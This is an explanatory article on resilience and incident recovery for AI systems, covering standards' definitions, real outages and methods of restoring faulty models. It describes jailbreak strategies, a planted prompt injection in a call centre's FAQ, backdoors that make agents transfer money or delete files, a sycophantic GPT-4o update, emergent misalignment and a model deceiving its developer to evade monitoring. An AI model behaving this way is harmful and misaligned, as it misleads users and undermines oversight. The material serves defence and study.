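# Resilience and prompt recovery from incidents as a requirement on AI systems

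## What resilience means for an AI system

Resilience is a system's ability to keep working acceptably after something goes wrong, or to recover soon. Engineers have long wanted it in power grids, aircraft and computer networks. Standards bodies and legislators now ask for it in artificial intelligence too, but their definitions differ. Under one definition, a system is resilient if it recovers quickly. Under others, it must also withstand the problem while it lasts, and the newest international standard also includes avoiding the problem.

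OpenAI had a fairly typical failure on 25 July 2026. At about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, a configuration update changed the routing of requests in a way that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. The service could no longer fetch essential user data, so logins, conversations and image generation failed for some users of the chatbot ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. By 2:50 engineers had restored the previous configuration (a rollback) and the errors stopped. They started again at 4:24, because a bug in the deployment system had kept the engineers' block on the bad configuration from working and an automated process had reinstalled that configuration. The engineers rolled back again, applied the block correctly, and had everything running by 4:58. OpenAI (2026) reported that it then fixed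 the bug and began adding checks to catch faulty configurations before they reach all users.

### The parts of a deployed system, and who runs them

The models played no part in that failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the AI vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition covers much more than the model, which is a file of weights, the numbers fixed by training. The system also includes the written instructions sent with every request (the system prompt), settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, filters that screen inputs and outputs, the data sources and tools the model can reach, and a lot of ordinary software for logins and routing.

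Any of these can fail while the weights stay exactly as they were. Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained through March and April 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
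- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every turn, so the assistant carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. This hurt the quality of the code, and the line came out on 20 April.

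The API was unaffected throughout. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the fault was in the software harness around the models, not in the models. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights would not have helped the users of either company.

Who can restore an AI system after a failure depends on who runs the part that broke. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. ISO/IEC has a longer list, with producers, partners and customers as separate roles. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model can change its own instructions and filters or switch the service off, but it cannot repair the model. The provider may also depend on a supplier to fix a fault. Two days before the configuration failure, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure supplier disrupted traffic in and out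 of one region, and OpenAI's services began to return errors at 7:44 a.m. They recovered at 11:16, but the supplier's automatic defences against traffic floods then set off a second wave of disruption, and the services were not fully back until about 2:26 p.m. (OpenAI, 2026). ISO and IEC had noted in a 2020 technical report, TR 24028, that where several parties are involved, one of the first things to settle is who has what control over whose AI system. India later adopted the report without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

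### How an incident unfolds

People who run such services usually divide an incident into phases. Onset is when the fault starts to affect the system, and detection is when a person notices it or a monitor flags it. Containment stops further harm before anyone has repaired the cause. The last phases are repair, return to service, and a review of what happened and why.

The phases do not always happen in that order. On 25 July OpenAI's rollback contained the problem and restored service in a single step, and the repair came last. This order is often sensible because users get their service back while engineers look for the cause. But it leaves the cause in place, and that night the gap between return and repair was long enough for the same fault to occur twice. OpenAI's public status page uses a cruder sequence. Its entry *Elevated error rates for ChatGPT users* (2026) opened as "investigating"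 at 12:02 a.m. on 14 January, moved to "monitoring" at 12:22 after engineers applied a mitigation, and closed as "resolved" at 1:03. Engineers spent about two thirds of that hour watching whether the mitigation held.

Detection is the phase that AI makes hardest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the production incidents. An outage is easy to notice, but silent degradation, in which a service still answers on time but less well, may set off no alarm. When Anthropic began investigating the complaints about Claude Code in early March, it could not at first distinguish them from the usual user complaints, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problem.

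It can be unclear when an incident starts and ends. OpenAI described the night of 25 July as one event with two periods of impact. That event lasted 179 minutes from first error to last, but counted as two incidents, it comes to 51 minutes and then 34. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved problems how to decide when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurrence counts as a new one. Any promise to recover "quickly" depends on the answers.

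### Which events count as AI incidents

Official definitions of an AI incident are mostly based on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four results: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", with a similar list but higher thresholds, such as requiring harm to health to be serious or fatal and disruption of infrastructure to be serious and irreversible.

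California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, has an even narrower category, the "critical safety incident". It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the California definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these laws defines "incident" on its own.

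The public databases cover a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository, a collection of AI incidents and controversies, includes sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm.

By these tests the 25 July outage is probably not an incident for the OECD or the EU, unless somebody's health or a critical service depended on the affected system, though it could well qualify for AIAAIC. The decline of Claude Code would fit even AIAAIC's definition poorly, because it was not sudden. A harm threshold is reasonable for deciding what a company must report or what a database should record, but it comes too late for recovery, since an operator has to act on a failure before anyone is hurt. In the context of recovery, an incident is any event that requires a response because an AI system has failed, been compromised by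 an attacker or caused harm.

### The competing definitions of resilience

TR 24028 has the narrowest definition. Clause 9.7 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines resilience as the ability of a system to "recover operational condition quickly following an incident". This covers recovery but not prevention, so a system that keeps working normally through an attack has not shown resilience in this sense. The clause allows a lower level of service than people normally expect, at a level the stakeholders define. But it sets no time limit for "quickly", and "operational condition" could mean either that the system is running or that it is running properly, a difference that matters a great deal for AI.

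The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two accounts of resilience in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. Under the first, AI systems are resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if they can maintain their functions and structure and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The second, in the next paragraph, is "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A system can easily meet one and not the other. For example, a system that collapses and restarts returns to normal function without having withstood the event, while one that drops into a reduced mode and stays there has degraded gracefully but never returned to normal. Neither account includes speed, though "normal function" is a higher bar than the "operational condition" of TR 24028.

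NIST's two accounts of resilience go back to its source. It adapted the first from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), which gives more than one definition of some terms for use in different domains and has two entries for resilience. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

The newest definition is also the broadest. ISO/IEC's *Systems resilience concepts* (2026), published in June 2026 as the standard ISO/IEC 9837, covers engineered systems in general. Its introduction describes resilience in terms of the capabilities to "avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity". The September 2024 draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems resilience concepts* (2024), formally defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity", where adversity is anything that can degrade that capability, from a software defect to a deliberate attack. According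 to a note to the draft definition, the capability people require under adversity can differ from what they require on a normal day. Quick recovery appears only in another note, as one of several abilities that resilience includes.

This is an improvement, because the test becomes whether people got what they needed rather than whether the system recovered. But the definition is so broad that it is hard to say what part of good security engineering it would exclude. The draft attaches 14 intermediate objectives and 44 techniques to it, including deceiving attackers and restricting access rights. It also treats resilience as achieving "one or more" of avoiding, withstanding and recovering, so a system with no means of recovery could pass if it avoided incidents.

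Systems engineers have argued for some time over whether resilience includes what happens before a system meets adversity. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in a systems engineering reference work, distinguishes a reactive perspective, which covers only what the system does afterwards, from a proactive one, which also covers what happens beforehand. The article adopts the position of a working group of systems engineers that wants both, and it requires a resilient system to achieve all three objectives. TR 24028 is reactive, and ISO/IEC 9837 is proactive.

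An older NIST definition, written for information systems generally, may serve AI better than any of these. *Cyber Resilience*, a collection of definitions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, reproduces it from a NIST catalogue of security controls. Under this definition, a resilient system must be able to keep operating under stress, perhaps in a degraded state, while maintaining its essential capabilities. It must also be able to recover in a time frame "consistent with mission needs", so the required speed depends on what the system is for.

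### Reliability, fault tolerance and robustness

Three neighbouring terms turn up wherever resilience does. Take a translation service that runs on eight servers.

NIST and TR 24028 both define reliability, in substance, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions, such as three months of normal use. TR 24028 adds that a reliable AI system consistently produces the same outputs for the same inputs, a criterion that fits AI badly. A model that gives the same wrong translation every time would meet it, while a good model that varies its phrasing would not.

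The service is fault-tolerant if it keeps operating while a fault is present, as when one server fails and the other seven carry the load, perhaps more slowly. It is robust if the translations stay good when users type in dialect, misspell half their words or try to trick the model. NIST defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including uses nobody originally planned for. The definition in TR 24028 covers "any circumstances", which no system could satisfy.

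Resilience, in the narrow sense, is how well a system recovers after all of these have failed. If a bad update takes down all eight servers, resilience depends on how soon the translations are back and how good they are.

The standards do not agree on how the four properties fit together. TR 24028 treats resilience and reliability as parts of robustness. NIST places robustness under validity and reliability, and pairs resilience with security. ISO/IEC (2024), a specification for evaluating the quality of AI systems, lists fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness as attributes of reliability. The draft of 9837 reverses the order of TR 24028, treating robustness as one means of achieving resilience and fault tolerance as one technique. These differences are partly a matter of classification, but they affect procurement, because a buyer who asks a supplier for a "robust" system may or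 may not have asked for one that recovers, depending on which document the contract cites.

### Trying the definitions on three cases

Suppose a chatbot crashes once a week and is back within two minutes each time, for an uptime of 99.98%. The chatbot is unreliable, but it is clearly resilient under TR 24028. It meets NIST's second account of resilience but not the first, because it doesn't withstand the crashes. Under ISO/IEC 9837, whether it is resilient depends on what people need from it. Two minutes of downtime hardly matter for a shop's help page but might be intolerable for a line that takes emergency calls.

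The recovery definition also leaves out repetition. The fiftieth crash from the same cause counts no worse than the first, although by then somebody has plainly neglected the review. ChatGPT users experienced a milder version of this problem in late 2026, when the service had three interruptions in two days and recovered fairly quickly each time. According to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, a disruption on 30 November lasted about an hour. The next morning a 46-minute problem affected the pages where customers check their usage, and a few hours later conversations and Codex began to fail. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* reported that this last outage ended the same day.

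Suppose a chatbot is never down but gives wrong answers for a month. It scores perfectly on the usual measure, availability, which ISO/IEC defines as being "accessible and usable on demand". Under TR 24028, the chatbot had nothing to recover from if "operational condition" means running, but if it means running properly, the chatbot failed and did not recover quickly. NIST's accounts also point towards failure, though less directly, since answers that get worse without warning are hardly a safe and graceful decline. Under ISO/IEC 9837, which handles the case best, the chatbot was not resilient because it lacked the required capability. This assumes that somebody had written down beforehand how often the answers must be right.

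Claude Code in the spring of 2026 is the nearest real parallel, though a mild one because the product stayed useful. The last fix came 47 days after the first of the three changes. One of the broader tests that Anthropic eventually ran found that the system-prompt line caused a 3% drop. A drop of that size matters to people who use a tool all day, and a standard based only on whether the service is up will miss it.

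One of the candidate metrics that Brtis and colleagues list divides the capability a system provides at each moment, C(t), by the minimum that people need, C_min, and averages the ratio over the period. If the chatbot that answers wrongly needs to get nine answers in ten right but gets only six right all month, its ratio is 0.67. The chatbot that crashes weekly scores 0.9998 if it otherwise just meets its minimum. Uptime ranks them the other way round, at 100% against 99.98%. Because the ratio can rise above 1, the average can hide a serious outage in a system that exceeds its minimum most of the time. There is no agreed method for assessing the resilience of AI systems yet. In November 2025 ISO and IEC opened a ballot on whether to start work on one, under the title *Resilience Assessment of AI Systems*.

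The last case is a bank that finds a fault in its credit-scoring model, switches the model off, and has staff decide applications by hand until the model is fixed weeks later. The AI system is not resilient under TR 24028, because it has not recovered. It has also not returned to normal function, as NIST's second account requires. Yet the bank behaved well, and customers still got decisions. This can count as resilience under ISO/IEC 9837 if the "system" is the whole lending service. The 2024 draft counts services as systems, allows people to be parts of a system, and lists substitution as a technique, meaning the use of elements from another source to restore a capability.

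How well staff can stand in for the model depends on their capacity. If the model handled 4,000 applications a day and the staff can manage 600, the backlog grows by 3,400 a day, and after two weeks the bank no longer has a working fallback. If the staff can keep up, that makes the bank resilient, not the model.

### The system, the organisation and society

So it matters whether a definition describes the AI system, as TR 24028 and NIST's framework do, or the organisation that uses it. The international standard on organisational resilience, as summarised in BSI's *ISO 22316 Security and Resilience*, concerns an organisation's ability to "absorb and adapt in a changing environment" so that it can meet its objectives and survive. The standard offers no absolute measure; organisations can only be more or less resilient. The EU's definition for critical entities, the operators of essential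 services, which Fraunhofer reproduces in another glossary, lists eight verbs from "prevent" to "recover". The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* applies the organisational sense to AI by defining AI resilience as an organisation's ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from failures that involve AI systems, agents or automated workflows, and the bank meets that definition.

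Everyday business use of "resilience" does not separate systems from organisations. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected views from more than 50 experts, who could not fully agree on the meaning. Backup teams used the term for restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, governance teams for having evidence for regulators, and infrastructure teams for not depending on a single model. The first meaning concerns a system, and the other two concern an organisation.

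Resilience at one level can also weaken resilience at another, or fail to ensure it. A deployer whose staff can work without the model may come through a failure unharmed and then feel little urgency about getting the model repaired. A provider may restore its model in minutes while a small firm that had built everything on it loses a day's orders.

Society is a third level, and its resilience depends on more than the resilience of each organisation in it. Definitions at this scale come mostly from work on disasters and climate. One in Fraunhofer's glossary describes resilience as the ability of a social or ecological system to absorb disturbances and keep its basic structure and ways of functioning. For AI, the concern is that many organisations depend on the same few providers. On 25 July a single configuration update disrupted a consumer chatbot, a developers' tool and an interface to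 other companies' software at once. If every lender in a country used the same credit model and kept no spare staff, each might have a tolerable plan for an hour's outage, but the country would still have no lending while the model was off. The OpenAI Foundation has committed funds to what, according to ITPro, it calls "societal resilience in the age of AI", alongside its spending on health.

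## Restoring a model or service to a state that can be trusted

The operator of a faulty AI system has seven main options. Roughly from fastest to slowest, it can switch off the faulty feature or tool, restrict users, add a filter, roll back to an earlier version, fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) until the fault goes away, try to remove the learned content behind the fault, or train the model again. The fast measures take minutes or hours and mostly just contain the harm. The slow ones are meant to remove the cause, but experiments suggest that they often hide it instead.

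### Switching off features and restricting users

The fastest measures work only where the operator still controls access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for developers of the most advanced models, sorts these measures into limits on particular users, frequency of use, model features and permitted uses, with full shutdown as the last resort.

They illustrate the idea with an invented case. A company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, which makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists then find such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for all customers except those it had already listed as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, once it has identified the attackers and added tracking.

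The speed of this response depends almost entirely on preparation before the incident. Someone has to have decided what triggers a restriction and who can order one. Customers need a fallback, and their contracts have to allow the provider to cut the service. A restriction doesn't change the model, so a lower hourly limit slows abuse but doesn't stop it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer has no practical way to enforce restrictions on copies that run on other people's machines.

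### How much to switch off

An operator who is unsure where a fault lies tends to switch off too much. This is the central concern of Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which rates an organisation's readiness on two scales. Observability is how far operators can monitor, in real time, the basis of a system's decisions, its internal state and the data flowing through it. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour when something goes wrong. The institute ties observability to detecting and analysing an incident, and controllability to containment and recovery. Combining the two gives four quadrants:

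| | Operators can control the system | Operators cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators can observe the system** | Ideal: they find the faulty part and isolate it | Limited control: they recognise the anomaly but cannot intervene |
| **Operators cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: they cannot find the cause, so they take excessive measures | Unmanaged: the most dangerous state |

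Poor observation can force staff to shut down more of a system than necessary. For example, a customer-service assistant might use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it looks up documents before it answers. It draws on twelve document collections and five tools, and it starts to reveal personal information. If the logs record which document each answer used, staff can remove that file. If the logs record only questions and answers, the leak could come from any of these seventeen sources or from the model itself, and staff can be sure they have stopped it only by turning everything off. Staff also need to be able to isolate the faulty part, so even a perfect log is of limited use if the system has a single off switch.

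The institute describes a similar case, also invented. An attacker hides an instruction in a call centre's list of frequently asked questions, and the assistant starts telling callers that all returns are free. Returns overwhelm the warehouse. The company that built the model and the company that fine-tuned it both report that their part is working normally, nobody can find the cause, and the call centre suspends its use of AI. In the better version, monitoring catches the suspicious edit and the system switches to a backup list without interrupting service.

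The institute wants operators to reach the ideal quadrant by keeping an up-to-date record of a system's models, training data, documents and tools, and of how they depend on one another. Operators would also keep a register of containment actions prepared in advance, such as cutting off one outside service or switching to another version of the model. An "AI as an Incident Judge" would use the record to infer the cause of a failure and choose the smallest sufficient shutdown. The judge is the weakest part of the proposal because it is itself an AI system and could misidentify the faulty component. But the institute also recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working during an anomaly.

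The book presents a conceptual framework with illustrative scenarios, so it is not evidence that organisations in the ideal quadrant recover faster. The quadrants are also coarse, and an organisation can only guess at its controllability until it has tested it. In OpenAI's outage of 25 July 2026, engineers had identified the bad configuration and had a way to block it, which looks like the ideal quadrant, but the block did not work and the configuration came back.

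### Adding a filter

A filter, often called a guardrail, is usually a smaller model that screens requests to the main model, its replies, or both. Developers can update it without changing the main model. Filters are most useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it was trained to refuse.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could adapt after seeing very few attacks. They took six known jailbreak strategies, such as writing a harmful request in a cipher or leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. For each strategy they gave the defence as little as one successful example, and had a language model write about 1,000 variations on it for different harmful requests. Of the five ways they compared of using this material, the best was to fine-tune the filter on the variations together with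 harmless requests. Averaged over three main models, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of altered versions of those attacks by 93.6%. The average success rate was 12% without the variations and about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

The experiment assumed that the developer could find successful jailbreaks afterwards by reviewing the model's outputs. It also left open whether repair after the fact is enough, and Peng and colleagues say that it may not be when a single harmful answer can do great damage. Their approach suits misuse in which each failure does little harm or the attacker needs a long series of answers.

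Later work shows why filters need constant repair. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing filter, LlamaGuard-8B, caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks from three jailbreak methods. The 12% was for requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a working product. It describes a set of AI agents that has updated the filter of the Chinese security company Sangfor since April 2026. Sangfor's security staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. One agent then writes some 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in about five hours. Another spends about three hours checking them and selecting the ones that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about. Training the new filter takes about six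 hours. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 when the filter needs an extra round of correction, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to human staff after two failed attempts.

These figures are impressive, but the 16 hours do not include the time an attack goes unnoticed or the time it takes to gather the examples. Dealing with a threat also does not mean blocking all of it. On requests for help with gambling, the original filter caught 43% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 18% of the harmless ones. After the update, the figures were 99% and 1.5%. On role-play prompts, the original filter caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones, so its catch rate alone would be misleading.

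Some designs avoid retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that consults three knowledge bases and updates them by searching for new jailbreak datasets and research papers without human involvement. It uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of quality, which seems risky because an attacker could publish a misleading dataset and inflate its popularity. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of each round because it makes their system harder to poison.

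Even an effective filter leaves the main model unchanged, so the original behaviour is still there if someone finds a way past the filter.

### Going back: the GPT-4o update that flattered users

Rolling back is usually the quickest way to replace a faulty model, if the operator has kept the earlier version and can still run it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported outright delusions.

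OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company rolled back a faulty model update. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Users had the faulty version for about four days.

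The update had passed the tests that OpenAI ran before releases:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, which was a different problem.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than about flattery.

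OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it and some of its researchers were working on related problems. It relied on the good numbers despite the testers' unease.

The user trial was a poor test because it relied, among other measures, on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. If people tend to approve of flattery, a test based on their approval will not catch a model that has learned to flatter them.

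The rollback removed the whole update, including changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI could not simply remove one faulty part, because its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem in combination. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and promised changes to training and system prompts, more user testing before release, and further evaluations.

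OpenAI went further in the second post, saying that problems in areas such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality would now count as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, considering an early trial for volunteers, and planning to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These were plans, so the posts contain no evidence of how well the new process worked. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

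### Fine-tuning the fault away

If no acceptable earlier version exists, or if the new one has improvements worth keeping, a developer can try to train the fault out. Much of the research on this concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

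In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that a misaligned model was surprisingly easy to repair. They made a version of GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, using about 120 examples, the rate of misaligned answers to 44 test questions had fallen to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

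In a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated examples may mainly suppress the spread of the fault, while examples from the same field do more to reverse it. They warn against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

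*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how quickly a misaligned model can be repaired. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and sound financial advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and was then hard to make misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make a repaired model misaligned again. Most of the results come from one model and one kind of advice, so they do not overturn the OpenAI finding, but they show that a superficial feature of the training data can easily make a model look repaired.

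Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for faults that standard tests miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. Misaligned answers were about ten times as frequent when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the insecure-code training data. Even then the rate was only 0.41%, compared with zero for a model never trained on insecure code.

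That small residue might be tolerable for many products. The same study found a far larger one when the bad examples were mixed with good ones from the start, as might happen if a contaminated batch got into a training set. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions but to 22% of those with the coding instruction, so a developer who relied on the ordinary questions would see almost none of the misalignment.

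Developers can also correct a model without retraining it. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Turning it down while the model ran suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same with four open models and brought their rates of misalignment back close to normal. The method requires access to the model's internals and prior work to find the right feature. It does not change the weights, so the correction has to run with every request.

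### Backdoors that nobody knows about

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears and then do what the attacker wants. Recovery is hard because the model's user may not know the trigger, the action it sets off, or even that there is a backdoor. A rollback helps only if an earlier version predates the attack, and someone who downloaded a model that was already compromised has no such version.

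Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect remedy in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away in the hope of removing the unknown one too. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as an agent with simulated banking, office and everyday tools. The triggers included place names, languages and a range of internet addresses, and the malicious actions included transferring money and deleting files.

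Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. Training the second backdoor away worked much better, and the original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

Even a few per cent is a poor result for an agent that can move money. Attackers can also plant several backdoors in the same model. In tests with up to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the second step still cleared 19 of the 21 combinations tested. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in a cleaned model's intermediate layers, even though the model's answer was normal. These traces could be harmless, or they could make the backdoor easier to bring back. Huang and colleagues also cite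 a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which some planted behaviours survived several kinds of safety training, and training against attacks may have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

A defender who knows something about the trigger has a more precise option. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) shows that backdoor behaviour can correspond to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which editing the weights can remove without any training. However, this direction overlaps with those that control refusals, so a crude edit causes a second incident by making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A more careful edit that leaves the refusal directions alone had the lowest attack success of the methods compared across six attacks and two model families, with little loss of safety or ability.

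### Removing what a model has learned

Sometimes the fault is that the training data included content that should never have been there, such as private records, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Machine unlearning aims to remove this content from the model without retraining it from scratch. The formal standard is demanding, since the unlearned model should be approximately indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without that content.

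*Position* (2026) argues that people use the term "unlearning" too loosely. It points out that if the data in F gave the model a useful skill, a properly unlearned model must lose as much of that skill as the retrained model would lack. A method designed to keep the skill may be a very useful form of editing or suppression, but it is not unlearning. The distinction matters for recovery because suppressed content remains in the model.

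Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether unlearned knowledge comes back. They applied six unlearning methods to an open model, Yi-6B, and then briefly fine-tuned it on the material it was supposed to have forgotten. One method cut accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and the fine-tuning brought it back to about 77%. This is a severe test because it assumes the attacker has the forgotten data. Fine-tuning on other data also restored the knowledge, but more slowly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites work in which even harmless, unrelated data restored some forgotten knowledge.

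Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it damages the rest of the model. They found permanent forgetting with no other damage, the ideal outcome, exceptionally hard to achieve and saw only one apparent case. Repeated requests made the damage worse, and after a long series of removals some models permanently lost general ability. A firm that receives deletion requests every month could therefore damage its model by complying with them one at a time.

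*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a newer unlearning method that resisted relearning better than earlier methods but still fell short of full retraining.

### Training again

Retraining without the bad data is the slowest and most expensive option, and researchers judge unlearning against it. Xu and colleagues call it prohibitively costly for large language models. Retraining also requires records of which data went into which version, and a good idea of which data caused the fault. Retraining on the same mixture with the same reward signals would probably reproduce the problem.

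The computation needed to retrain a model depends on its size, however. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters, and each update trains a new version from the same base model on all the data collected so far, which takes about six hours on eight high-end chips. Ming and colleagues chose this over continuing from the previous version partly because the company can discard a bad update without anything carrying over into the next one. Developers of large models can do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping the version from before the last stage of training and repeating only that stage, but this doesn't help if the fault entered earlier.

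### Deciding when recovery is complete

A service can be back long before anyone has good reason to trust it. The experiments suggest what a restored model should have to pass before it returns to full use:

- **The original fault, in the setting where it arose.** Dubiński and colleagues show that general questions can miss a fault that appears when a prompt resembles the bad training data.
- **Faults that earlier repairs fixed.** A new correction can undo an old one.
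- **Refusals of harmful requests**, because removing a backdoor or retraining a model can weaken them.
- **Harmless requests**, so that the repair does not simply make the system refuse more.
- **Attempts to bring the fault back**, particularly where customers can fine-tune the model or download it.

Sangfor puts a new filter into use only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The F1 score falls both when the filter misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. If the filter scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates fresh training data. In all other cases, a filter that fails gets a round of corrective training and another test, and after a second failure the case goes to a person.

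Because the rule compares each version only with the one before, a filter could lose 4 points on an old threat in every round and still pass each time. This did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report, in which the score on the oldest threat stayed between 95 and 97, but a fixed minimum score for each earlier threat would be safer.

The number of test questions matters as much as their content. If a repaired model gives a misaligned answer 0.41% of the time, a tester needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With 100 answers, the chance is about a third. A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that a rare fault is gone, which is one reason to look at a model's internals as well. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests still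 showed no misalignment. This is promising as an early warning, but they already knew what fault they were looking for, and nobody has shown that such a check would reliably reveal an unfamiliar one.

After the tests, the operator returns the model to a small share of users first, while staff watch for the fault. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that this works only if staff measure the right thing. OpenAI had already run a small trial of the faulty model, and users in the trial liked it.

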